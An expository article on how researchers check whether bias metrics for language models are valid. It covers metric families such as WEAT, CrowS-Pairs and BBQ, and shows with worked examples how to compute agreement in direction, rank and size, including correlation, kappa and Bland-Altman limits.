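# Agreement and correlation as validity tests for bias metrics

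## Bias metrics and the lack of a trusted reference

Social bias in a language model is a tendency to treat or describe social groups, such as women and men, unequally. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) ties the term to unequal treatment or outcomes that arise from historical and structural differences in power. Researchers measure this tendency with bias metrics, each of which combines a dataset or set of prompts with a rule that turns a model's internals or outputs into a score. Dozens of these metrics exist, and their scores have practical uses. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and companies that buy AI systems increasingly ask which model does best on a fairness test.

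Whether a model appears biased can depend heavily on the test. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) applied ten metrics of occupational gender bias to ten leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The results are on a common scale where zero is neutral, positive scores favour men or match the stereotype, and negative scores favour women. GPT-5.2 scored 0.00 on BBQ, a question-answering test. It scored −0.62 on a hiring test that made it choose between two equal candidates, which implies that it picked the woman about four times in five. On a test of model-written personas, it scored +0.16, a mild lean towards the stereotype. An auditor who ran only BBQ would call GPT-5.2 fair, while one who ran only the hiring test would call it biased against men. The figures are rough, because Guey and colleagues rebuilt the tests themselves and used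 only 12 to 40 items for each (12 for hiring), but the three results still seem too different to describe with the single word "biased".

### The main families of metric

Gallegos and colleagues sort metrics by whether they use a model's embeddings, the probabilities it assigns to words, or the text it generates. Researchers usually call the first two kinds intrinsic because they score the model's internals, while extrinsic metrics score its behaviour in a task. The survey also separates datasets from scoring rules, because researchers can often score one dataset in several ways.

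**Association in embeddings.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with similar uses get similar lists. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) adapts a psychological procedure, the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys and researchers time them. As *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) explains, WEAT replaces the reaction times with similarities between embeddings. It needs four word lists. One version, printed in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), has science words (physics, nasa, experiment), arts words (poetry, dance, symphony) and male words (he, brother, son), which the tester sets against female words. For each science or arts word w, the tester computes

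s(w) = average similarity of w to the male words − average similarity of w to the female words.

The score is the average of s over the science words minus its average over the arts words, divided by the standard deviation of s over both lists. A positive score means that science lies closer to men than the arts do.

Developers of closed models do not always release embeddings, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, used a prompt instead to measure associations. They give the model a shuffled list of words and ask it to write one of two names, say Julia or Ben, after each. The score is the share of Julia's words that concern weddings, plus the share of Ben's words that concern the office, minus 1. If all seven of Julia's words are wedding words and all seven of Ben's are office words, the score is 1, the maximum. If the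 counts are three of seven and six of seven, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.29.

This test, too, can disagree with BBQ. In the journal version of the work, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" on 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions. Yet in a sample answer to the association prompt, the same model attached "black" to all eight negative words and "white" to all eight positive ones. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports a similar result for seven models, which showed no bias when asked outright but mostly paired negative words with "transgender", in both English and Spanish.

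**Sentence probabilities.** The *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) dataset holds 1,508 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair is about a historically disadvantaged group in the United States, and the other is identical except that it names an advantaged group. A pair might be "The woman was too emotional to run the company" and "The man was too emotional to run the company". The tester checks which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) lists two ways to do this. One uses the ordinary log-probability of the sentence. The other, for models trained to fill in blanks, uses a pseudo-likelihood, which hides the words one at a time and adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to them. A model with no preference would favour the stereotype in half of the pairs.

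StereoSet adds a third, meaningless option. For "My sister is very ___", the choices might be "emotional", "logical" and "rectangular". *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) notes that the extra option lets testers distinguish a model's preference for stereotypes from poor language ability.

**Question answering.** BBQ asks questions about short descriptions, and in the ambiguous half of the dataset the description leaves the answer open: "A man and a woman were waiting for their interviews. Who was worried about the maths test?" The model can choose the man, the woman or a neutral option such as "not enough info", which is the correct answer. The bias score measures how far wrong answers lean towards the stereotype, so a model that always picks the neutral option scores zero. GPT-5.2 scored 0.00 in much this way. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning et al.,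 2026) cautions that a high rate of neutral answers may hide disparities that appear when the model has to give a non-neutral answer.

**Sentiment or toxicity of generated text.** BOLD gives the model the opening words of a passage to continue. A tester might use a classifier to rate the sentiment or toxicity of continuations of "The actress began her career" and "The actor began his career", then compare the ratings. HONEST has the model complete templates such as "The woman dreams of being a ___" and counts how many completions appear in a dictionary of hurtful words. In both cases, the score depends on the classifier or dictionary as well as on the model.

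Some bias metrics use a second **language model as a judge**. The tester might have one model write reference letters for Mary and for James from identical records, then ask the judge which letter makes its subject sound more capable. This method can score long, free-form answers that a dictionary can't, but the judge's own biases also affect the result.

Some bias tests have a model make decisions about people who differ only in name. Marcuzzi and colleagues give a toy example in which a school needs a maths teacher. In one format, the model answers yes or no to "Should the school hire Mary?" and, separately, to the same question about James. In the other, the model is given both names and must pick one. The first format resembles a metric called Discrim-Eval and the second resembles the hiring test on which GPT-5.2 favoured women, so even tests that swap names require different things of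 a model.

### Constructs, reliability and validity

Each of these procedures yields a number, but that doesn't establish what the number measures. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought vocabulary for this problem from the social sciences into computer science. A construct is a quantity that researchers want to measure but often can't observe directly. Their standard example is socioeconomic status. To measure a construct, researchers must operationalise it, which means linking it to something observable, such as income. The link rests on assumptions and can fail. For example, an artist with a large fortune and a small income has a higher socioeconomic status than the income suggests.

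In the same way, "a tendency to link occupations with men or women" is a construct, and WEAT, BBQ and the hiring test are different operationalisations of it, or perhaps of three different constructs that share a name. The second possibility is why disagreement among bias metrics is so hard to interpret.

Reliability concerns whether a measurement repeats. Jacobs and Wallach start from the simplest case, a person's height, where each reading equals the true height plus an error:

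reading = h + ε.

If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true value, h. A measure with large errors is still unreliable. For example, a statistical model of teaching quality rated a New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A bias metric would be similarly unreliable if a new sample of items, written to the same design, gave the same model a quite different score.

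Validity concerns whether a measurement captures the right thing, and repeating the measurement does not guarantee it. Suppose the heights come from dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by a larger amount. Averaging ten thousand profiles gives a very stable figure that is still too high. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models as judges, makes the same distinction, treating random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

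What researchers can do with a bad metric depends on whether it is unreliable or invalid. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) argues that the theory behind an unreliable metric may be sound and only the execution poor, so researchers could keep the theory and build better items. An invalid metric may still measure some other bias well, but adding more items of the same kind would not help it measure the intended one.

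### Convergent and discriminant validity

Reliability is fairly easy to check because it requires only more data of the same sort. Validity is harder to check. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and describe seven aspects that researchers can examine. Two of these rest on correlations between measures, and both come from *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, by the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959).

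Convergent validity is evidence from agreement. If two procedures measure the same trait, people who score high on one should score high on the other. Campbell and Fiske insisted that the procedures be independent, because two near-copies of a test will agree whatever they measure. They placed reliability and validity on one continuum, with reliability as agreement between "maximally similar methods" and validity as agreement between "maximally different" ones. On that view, two halves of BBQ that rank models alike show that BBQ is reliable, while a match between BBQ and a hiring test would be some evidence of validity.

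Evidence of discriminant validity is that a metric correlates more weakly with measures of other things than with other measures of the same thing. In Campbell and Fiske's classic example, a 1930s test of social intelligence lacked this evidence. Three of its subtests, which used different kinds of task, correlated with one another at .23 to .31, but at .29 to .40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used yet another kind of task. These correlations gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate trait. A gender-bias metric would fail in the same way if its scores correlated more strongly with general reasoning skill than with other measures of gender bias.

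Bias metrics score language models rather than people. Researchers apply several metrics to the same set of models and check whether the scores show bias in the same direction, rank the models similarly or correlate.

### The missing reference standard

Later writers added a condition to convergent validity. Jacobs and Wallach require a new measure to correlate with other measures of the same construct whose validity researchers have already established. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, describe the traditional test the same way, but note that "few, if any" AI benchmarks have passed such a validation. A new bias metric therefore gets compared with older ones that may be wrong. In practice, the use of "convergent validity" has loosened. For example, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, quote the strict definition,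 then use the term for agreement between two automatic ways of scoring whether a model uses the wrong pronouns for someone, without treating either as the established one.

Doctors can check some medical tests against a reference standard, a measurement they already trust to be right. For example, a hospital can measure how well a scan detects breast cancer by following up with biopsies, in which a pathologist examines a piece of the tissue under a microscope. If the biopsies confirm cancer in 100 women and the scan had flagged 80 of them, the scan's detection rate is 80%. If a second scan disagrees with the first about a patient, the biopsy shows which one was wrong. A biopsy can serve as the reference standard because the pathologist is examining the thing that the word "cancer" refers to. Pathologists make mistakes, but doctors broadly agree on what a pathologist is looking for.

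Nothing plays that part for bias in language models, and the trouble starts with the definition. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found the motivations often vague or inconsistent. About a third of the papers gave no moral reason for studying bias at all, and many of these worried about system performance instead. Even papers on the same task, such as machine translation, defined bias differently. Their best illustration is a set of three findings that all go by the name "racial bias":

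- embeddings that place names common among African Americans closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones;
- sentiment software that gives different scores to sentences when they contain such names;
- toxicity filters that rate tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive.

The first two concern how a system handles mentions of a group, while the third concerns how it treats people who write in a certain way. An engineer could fix one without changing the others. Blodgett and colleagues also found that thirty of the papers gave allocational harm, the unfair distribution of things like jobs or loans, as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a technique that addressed it.

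Psychology doesn't supply a trusted standard. WEAT and the word-association prompt both descend from the Implicit Association Test, which itself needs validating. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have long argued over what that test measures in people.

Stricter definitions would help, but they would probably produce several reference standards instead of one. GPT-5.2, for example, picked women four times in five in the hiring test. Gallegos and colleagues define group fairness as approximate parity between groups on some chosen outcome, which this preference clearly violates. Their definition of social bias, however, refers to differences in treatment that arise from historical inequalities of power, and a preference for the group that has usually lost out in hiring fits that definition poorly. No amount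 of data would settle which definition an auditor should use. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an "essentially contested" construct for this reason, and say that many apparent disputes over formulas are really about values.

In practice, researchers compare unvalidated metrics with one another and try to draw conclusions from how well they agree. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this can produce "a false sense of security". Their example is COMPAS, a system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses new arrests to measure new crimes, so it misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. Other risk scores built on arrests would share this flaw, and they would probably correlate well with COMPAS.

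## Computing agreement in direction, rank and size

Two bias metrics can agree on which group a model favours, which models are most biased, or how large the bias is. Agreement of one kind does not guarantee the others. Suppose metrics A, B and C score six models for gender bias from −1 to 1, where zero is neutral and a positive score means the model favours men.

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
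| 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

A and B rank the models in the same order, and their correlation is 0.997. But all six models favour men on A, while five of them favour women on B. A company choosing the most male-leaning or female-leaning model would pick the same one using either metric, but a regulator checking whether the models disadvantage women would reach opposite conclusions about five of the six. A and C agree in sign for every model, yet their correlation is −0.09, so a model's score on A is almost no help in predicting its score on C.

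### The unit of comparison

The researcher first decides what counts as one case, usually a model. The researcher applies every metric to the same set of models, called the panel, so that each model gets one score per metric, and then correlates the scores across the panel. A case can also be a single item if both metrics use the same items, as when two judges grade the same reference letters. BBQ and a hiring test have no items in common, so they can't be compared this way. A case can also be a group. For example, the researcher could use each metric to rank forty occupations by how strongly one model links them with men, then compare the two rankings.

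Results for one unit of analysis, such as the letter, don't necessarily hold for another, such as the model. Two judges might disagree about many single letters and still rank the models identically because their errors cancel out in the averages. If the models are almost tied, the judges might rank them differently despite agreeing about nearly every letter.

Some studies compute agreement over combinations of a model and a test condition. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) correlates bias in English with bias in Mandarin over every pairing of a model with an emergency scenario. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) measured how often 24 models refuse requests for help in gaining power or taking it from someone else. A language model judged what counted as a refusal, so they had a second judge regrade the answers of five models. For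 each of the five, they computed how much refusals of power grabs changed when the user or the target had a stated nationality, or when the user was an AI agent. Of the 75 resulting changes, 71 had the same sign under both judges, and the two judges' sets of changes correlated at 0.87. This is good evidence that the choice of judge did not drive the direction of the results for these models, but weaker evidence about models in general, because the changes come from only five models and all fifteen changes for a model share one baseline.

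### Aligning the scales

Next, higher scores have to mean the same thing on both metrics. *Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) lists thirty fairness metrics, some with an ideal value of 0 and others of 1. If a tool accepts 30% of women and 60% of men, the difference is −0.30 and the ratio is 0.5. Both values mean that women do worse, but only the difference is negative. Taking the natural logarithm of the ratio fixes this by turning a ratio of 1 into 0 and a ratio of 0.5 into −0.69. For CrowS-Pairs, whose neutral score is 50%, the researcher can subtract 50.

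Some metrics also run in opposite directions, so that one rises when the other falls. *Fair Enough* lists the gap between groups in the true positive rate and the gap in the false negative rate. In hiring, these rates would be the shares of qualified applicants whom the tool accepts and rejects. The two rates add up to 1 within each group, so one gap is always the negative of the other. Anyone who forgot to reverse the sign of one would find a correlation of −1 between two metrics that contain identical information.

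Flipping a score's sign or shifting its zero point can't fix every mismatch. Guey and colleagues' scale, for example, gives positive scores both for favouring men and for matching the stereotype. A model that links nurses with women matches the stereotype without favouring men, so two positive scores on that scale can indicate bias in different directions.

### What absolute scores lose

Researchers who care only about how far a model is from neutral sometimes drop the signs. In the six-model example, this turns B into 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and its correlation with A goes from 0.997 to −0.996. The correlation reverses because the signed scores on B order the models from most pro-female to most pro-male, while the absolute scores order them from most biased to least. Absolute scores also give models at −0.5 and +0.5 the same value.

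There is a good reason to use them all the same. If half of the models favour one group and half favour the other, the signed scores average out to about zero and hide the bias. Martorell and colleagues therefore report both kinds. Their score compares two versions of the same requests, for example with the two parties' countries swapped. If a model refuses b requests only in the first version and c only in the second, its signed bias is

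(b − c) / (b + c).

Chance alone makes the absolute value of this score positive. Martorell and colleagues point out that a model that changes its verdict on just four requests will often split them three to one, which gives 0.5. For a model with no bias, the average absolute score is 0.375 with four changes and only about 0.08 with a hundred. They subtract this expected value before reporting results. After the subtraction, the score was 0.14 for requests between the American and Chinese sides and −0.004 for pairs of neutral countries, where no bias should appear.

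Without that subtraction, noise in absolute scores can create agreement between metrics. Suppose some models rarely commit to an answer on either of two tests. Their scores depend on few informative items, so noise raises their absolute scores on both tests, and these models appear to be the most biased on both.

### Neutral answers

Researchers also need a rule for neutral answers, such as BBQ's "not enough info". *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examines the equivalent problem for judges that may reply that they cannot assess an answer. Researchers can drop these cases, merge them with the negative verdicts or keep them as a third category. In a worked example with 100 judgements, agreement between a judge and a human is 71% with the first method, 70% with the second and 60% with the third. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that the choice is more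 than data cleaning because each method measures something different.

How a tester treats neutral answers can greatly change a bias score. If a model gives 96 neutral answers and four stereotyped ones, it scores the maximum of 1 when the tester drops the neutral answers and 0.04 when the tester counts them as zeros. Either figure is defensible, but comparing one metric scored the first way with another scored the second way would mostly measure how often models stay neutral. The police-dispatch audit drops refusals and unclear answers and reports their rate separately, which at least lets readers see how much of the data a score leaves out.

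A total score of exactly zero has no sign, so GPT-5.2's 0.00 on BBQ neither agrees nor disagrees in direction with its −0.62 on the hiring test. Researchers can leave such pairs out or treat "neutral" as a third direction, as long as they report which they chose.

### Correlation and rank order

**Pearson's r** measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If x and y are a model's scores on two metrics, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the panel, then

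r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²].

The top of the fraction is positive when models above average on one metric tend to be above average on the other. The bottom keeps the result between −1 and 1. For A and C, the top is −0.015 and the bottom is 0.175, so r is −0.09. The formula uses only each score's distance from its metric's average, so the fact that B's scores are much lower than A's does not affect r.

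Models with extreme scores have more influence on r, as *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes. Adding a seventh model that scores −1 on both A and C raises the correlation between them from −0.09 to 0.89, although it is still −0.09 across the other six models.

**Spearman's rho** reduces this problem by replacing the scores with ranks. With n models, no ties, and d as the difference between a model's two ranks,

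ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

A and C again get −0.09, but adding the seventh model now raises the figure only to 0.32. Ranks also help when two metrics rise together but not in a straight line. The research organisation Epoch AI uses Spearman's rho to compare capability benchmarks because scores flatten out as models approach the top of a test. Bias scores can flatten too, for instance when most models on a panel give almost only neutral answers.

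**Kendall's tau** looks at pairs of models. If C is the number of pairs that both metrics put in the same order, and D the number that they put in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2].

Six models make fifteen pairs. Metrics A and C order seven of them the same way and eight the opposite way, so τ = −1/15, or about −0.07. *Signal and Noise* (2025) shows that, without ties, τ is a rescaled version of the share of pairs in the same order, which equals (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.6 therefore means the metrics agree on 80% of pairs. This share is probably the easiest of these numbers to explain to someone choosing between two models.

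Different coefficients need different thresholds for agreement. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, compared pairs of well-known benchmarks and found that tau was about 0.2 lower than Pearson's r on the same data. They cite one paper that required 0.8 for both rank and score correlations, and another that required 0.7 for ranks alone. The same pair of metrics could pass or fail such a test depending on the coefficient used.

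**Kendall's W** covers more than two metrics at once. The researcher adds up each model's ranks over all m metrics and calculates S, the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their average. Then

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)].

W is 1 if all the metrics rank the models identically and 0 if the totals are all equal. For A, B and C the totals are 5, 10, 7, 13, 12 and 16, which gives W = 0.52. Two of these metrics agree perfectly and the third agrees with neither, so a moderate W does not mean that all three agree moderately. W is also inflated when there are few metrics, because unrelated rankings produce an average W of 1/m for m metrics, or 0.33 for three. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports W next to the correlation for each pair, which makes it easy to spot a metric that disagrees with the others.

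### Direction and chance agreement

The **directional agreement rate** is the share of cases in which two metrics have the same sign. It is one in six for A and B, and six in six for A and C.

A high rate can be nearly worthless. Suppose two metrics are each positive on 90% of items but have nothing to do with each other. They will both be positive on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both negative on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. **Cohen's kappa** measures how much of the possible agreement beyond this level the metrics achieve. If pₒ is the observed rate and pₑ the rate expected by chance,

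κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

An observed rate of 85% gives κ = (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.17. Martorell and colleagues report an extreme case, in which human annotators found six harmful answers in a sample of 60 and the judge found none. The two agreed on 90% of the answers, but kappa was 0.00, so the researchers discarded the judge's verdicts on harm. Their 71 matching signs out of 75 may also slightly overstate how well the judges agree. Average refusals rose in the changed conditions under both judges, so most of the signs were probably positive and many would have matched by chance.

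Kappa depends on how one defines chance agreement, pₑ. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues, 2024) reviews nine statistics, most of which put a different value of pₑ into the same formula. Bennett's S always sets pₑ to one half, as if each verdict were a coin toss. With 85% agreement, S is 0.70 where kappa was 0.17. Some critics say that S merely rescales the raw agreement rate. Others say that kappa falls sharply whenever one verdict is rare, which matters for bias metrics. If 90% of items really elicit a pro-male answer, two accurate metrics will both be positive most of the time, and kappa treats much of that agreement as chance.

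Reporting the full counts avoids having to settle the argument. Take 200 items with the rates above: both metrics are positive on 165, both are negative on 5, and they disagree on 30. Tian and colleagues repeat a suggestion from earlier statisticians to calculate agreement separately for positive and negative results. Agreement is 2 × 165/(2 × 165 + 30), or 92%, for positive results, which indicate that an item favours men. It is only 2 × 5/(2 × 5 + 30), or 25%, for negative results, which indicate that an item favours women.

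The **Matthews coefficient** is another summary of the same counts. If a is the number of cases where both metrics are positive, d the number where both are negative, and b and c the two kinds of disagreement,

MCC = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

For the 200 items it is 600/3600, or 0.17, the same as kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch show that when each metric has only two possible outputs and produces both at least once, the Matthews coefficient, Pearson's r, Spearman's rho, the phi coefficient and the version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties (tau-b) are all equal. Spearman's rho matches Pearson's r, for example, because ranking a list of zeros and ones only replaces them with two other numbers, and r doesn't depend on which two. If a paper reduces bias to "favours men" or "favours women", reporting three of these coefficients therefore gives no more information than reporting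 one.

Kappa equals the Matthews coefficient when two metrics are positive equally often and is closer to zero otherwise, so it adds information only when the positive rates differ. If one metric is positive on 50 of 100 items, and another is positive on those 50 and 40 more, the Matthews coefficient is 0.33 and kappa is 0.20.

The level of averaging also affects measured agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a judge applying two criteria, an easy one with a kappa of 0.9 and a hard, rarely met one with a kappa of 0.2. Averaging the two kappas gives 0.55, but pooling all the decisions gives about 0.85. If a bias metric has many gender items and few disability items, pooling them could likewise hide poor agreement on disability.

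None of this helps with the six models. A and C are both positive for every model, so chance agreement is 100% and kappa is zero divided by zero. With B, observed and chance agreement are both one in six, so kappa is 0. The signs show which side of zero the panel as a whole falls on under A, but not whether A distinguishes between the models.

### Agreement in size

Medical researchers distinguished correlation from agreement long before AI researchers did. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large meter and a small one. The correlation was 0.94, but the small meter could read as much as 80 litres per minute below the large one or 76 above it, which is too much for clinical use. Correlation is perfect if the points lie on some straight line, even if it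 isn't the line where both readings are equal, as agreement requires. For example, a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high correlates perfectly with an accurate one.

Bland and Altman proposed subtracting one reading from the other for each person and reporting the range in which most differences fall:

limits of agreement = average difference ± 2 × standard deviation of the differences.

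For A minus B, the average difference is 0.59 and the limits are about 0.55 and 0.63, so B is almost exactly A minus 0.59. For A minus C, the average difference is zero, but the limits are about −0.55 and 0.55, a span wider than the whole range of scores on either metric. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends the concordance correlation coefficient for summarizing this comparison in a single number. Its formula is like Pearson's, but with the squared difference between the averages added to the denominator. The coefficient for A and B is 0.15, compared with a Pearson correlation of 0.997.

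When two instruments differ by a steady amount, as A and B do, Bland and Altman would correct one of them by the average gap. This correction has much larger consequences for a bias metric, because it moves the zero point and so changes which group the models appear to favour. Before making it, someone would have to know whether A or B has its zero in the right place.

Limits of agreement also require both metrics to use the same units. WEAT is measured in standard deviations of word similarity and a hiring test in shares of candidates, so the difference between their scores has no meaning. Converting each metric to standard scores, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, doesn't solve this, because it erases the average difference between the metrics that the method should detect. Rescaling both metrics to run from −1 to 1 isn't enough either, since a score of 0.5 may represent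 far more bias on one test than on the other. In practice, limits of agreement suit two judges that score the same answers, or two versions of one test. Martorell and colleagues' judges, for example, nearly always agreed on the direction of a change, but one counted 16% of the original English answers as refusals and the other 12%.

Bland and Altman also warn that correlation depends on how varied the cases are. The meters correlated at 0.88 among people who breathed out at under 500 litres per minute and at 0.90 among the rest, both lower than the 0.94 for everyone together, although the meters were no worse in either group. Perlitz and colleagues found the same effect with language models: benchmarks agreed less about models that were close together in the rankings than about models picked at random. Two metrics will therefore look more alike on a panel that runs from small, old models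 to the newest ones than on a panel of five leading models, which is closer to the choice a buyer is likely to face.

### Sampling error in small panels

Most panels are small, and correlations over small panels are very uncertain. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval uses a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3).

If r = 0.3 over ten models, Fisher's z is 0.31 and its standard error is 0.38. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.43 to 1.05, which converts back to correlations of about −0.41 to 0.78. The data are consistent with anything from moderate disagreement to strong agreement between the metrics. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.3 from zero would take about 44 models.

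Rank correlations are no more precise. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) puts the standard error at about 0.27 for fifteen models when the true correlation is near zero, which is small enough to distinguish strong agreement from none but not much more. Perlitz and colleagues redrew their panels at random. With few models, the results had a standard deviation of nearly 0.25, and tau for one pair of benchmarks ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. They advise using at least ten models, drawn from the whole range available. Given the interval above, ten seems a bare minimum.

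These figures account only for chance variation in which models are on the panel. The choice of items is a second source of error, which also tends to lower correlations and has a separate correction. Researchers can estimate this error by redrawing the items at random many times and recalculating the result each time. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend redrawing related judgements together, because treating them as independent makes the result look too certain.

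### Permutation tests and model families

A permutation test checks whether a correlation could easily have arisen by chance. The researcher repeatedly shuffles one metric's scores among the models and recalculates the correlation. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as far from zero as the real one. Six models' scores can be arranged in 720 ways, and only two of these give A and B a correlation as strong as 0.997 in either direction, so p is about 0.003. For A and C, about nine in ten shuffles give a correlation at least as far from zero as the real one, so p is about 0.9.

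The p-value for agreement in direction depends on whether the researcher shuffles C's scores or randomizes their signs. C's scores are all positive, so every shuffle matches A's signs six times out of six, and p = 1. If the researcher instead tosses a coin for the sign of each of C's scores, the probability of six matches is only 1 in 64. The coin tosses test whether C leans towards men at all, while the shuffles test whether A and C agree about which models do.

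When only a few models are compared, even perfect agreement in rank is weak evidence. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) compares many benchmarks with human ratings over four models, all chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. Two unrelated tests have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking four models in the same order, so some perfect matches are almost certain among hundreds of comparisons.

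Another problem is that all four models are Llamas. Shuffling assumes that any model's score could equally well have belonged to another, but models from one developer often share training data and methods. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) finds that opinion biases tend to correlate more strongly between models from the same family, such as two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, than between models from different providers. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) examined which languages AI evaluators score too generously. Two evaluators built on the same Llama model correlated at 0.59, while some pairs from different families had correlations close to zero.

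Suppose a panel has ten models, five from each of two families, with nearly identical scores within each family. Any two metrics that both score the first family higher will have a correlation close to 1, which will be highly significant in an ordinary permutation test. But the panel effectively has only two data points, and two unrelated metrics would rank the families in the same order half the time.

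Martorell and colleagues' panel is much better, with 24 models from sixteen developers. They found that models ranked similarly by refusal rate across types of request, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.88, and tested this with 10,000 shuffles. The shuffles treat three Qwen models from Alibaba and three GPT-5.6 models from OpenAI as independent of one another. But even if each developer counted only once, the standard error would be about 0.26, and the lowest correlation would still be more than twice that.

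Researchers can account for model families by keeping one language model from each, by averaging within families or by shuffling whole families at a time. Linguists, who have the same problem with related languages, use statistical models that estimate one correlation between families and another within them. *Computational Typology* (2025) uses this approach to estimate how strongly the placement of prefixes and suffixes correlates with the placement of words such as "in". The remaining correlation at the level of individual languages was 0.50, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.98. A panel of a dozen language models from four or five developers would probably give an interval at least as wide.

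## Comparing scores of a model's internals with its behaviour in tasks

WEAT was first used to show that embeddings contain human-like associations. Running it takes far less work than building a hiring tool and checking whom it rejects, so researchers soon began using it to judge how biased a model was and whether a debiasing method had worked. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences. Using it this way assumes that embeddings with lower scores lead to fairer software, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no research that had checked this.

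Correlation became the usual check on this assumption. If it holds, embeddings with higher WEAT scores should produce more biased software. The check treats the extrinsic metric as the reference standard, although nobody had validated that metric either. Researchers trusted it more because it measures something closer to the harm. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) points out that a hiring filter does obvious damage when it passes over qualified women, while the consequences of male names lying closer to career words are unclear.

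The studies from 2020 to 2024 tested embeddings and models that are now old, but they identified most of the ways such a comparison can go wrong.

### Debiased and overbiased embeddings

A correlation needs a range of scores, and one set of embeddings supplies only one score per metric. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues created a range by making embeddings less biased and more biased on purpose. They did this in two ways:

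- **Dataset balancing** changes the training text. To debias, they deleted some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper". To overbias, they deleted some that went against it, such as the same sentence with "He". They removed less than 5% of the text each time, then trained new embeddings.
- **Attract-Repel** changes finished embeddings by pulling some pairs of words together and pushing others apart. To debias, it moves "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst". To overbias, it does the reverse.

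After each change, they measured WEAT again, trained a system for some task on the altered embeddings, measured that system's bias, and plotted the two scores as one point on a scatterplot. This design tests whether lowering WEAT makes the finished system fairer, which is what a developer needs to know. A buyer needs to know whether the model with the lower score is the less biased one, which can be tested with a panel of unrelated models. Deliberately altered bias can also serve as a partial reference standard, but here it was used only to produce a range of scores.

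One task was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. The WinoBias dataset has sentences such as "The mechanic phoned the receptionist because he was running late", and versions with the pronoun's gender swapped. A biased system does better when the right answer fits the stereotype. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

The researchers compared precision and recall between groups. Suppose 100 tweets aimed at women are hateful, and a detector flags 80 tweets aimed at women, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. Low precision means the detector censors harmless tweets, and low recall means it lets abuse through. The bias score is the difference in precision or recall between two groups or, for WinoBias, between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

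Measuring bias in Spanish required new word lists. In an existing translation of WEAT, nearly all the nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, and words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of these nouns with words that have masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica". They also wrote a test of bias against migrants, which compares names common among migrants with other names.

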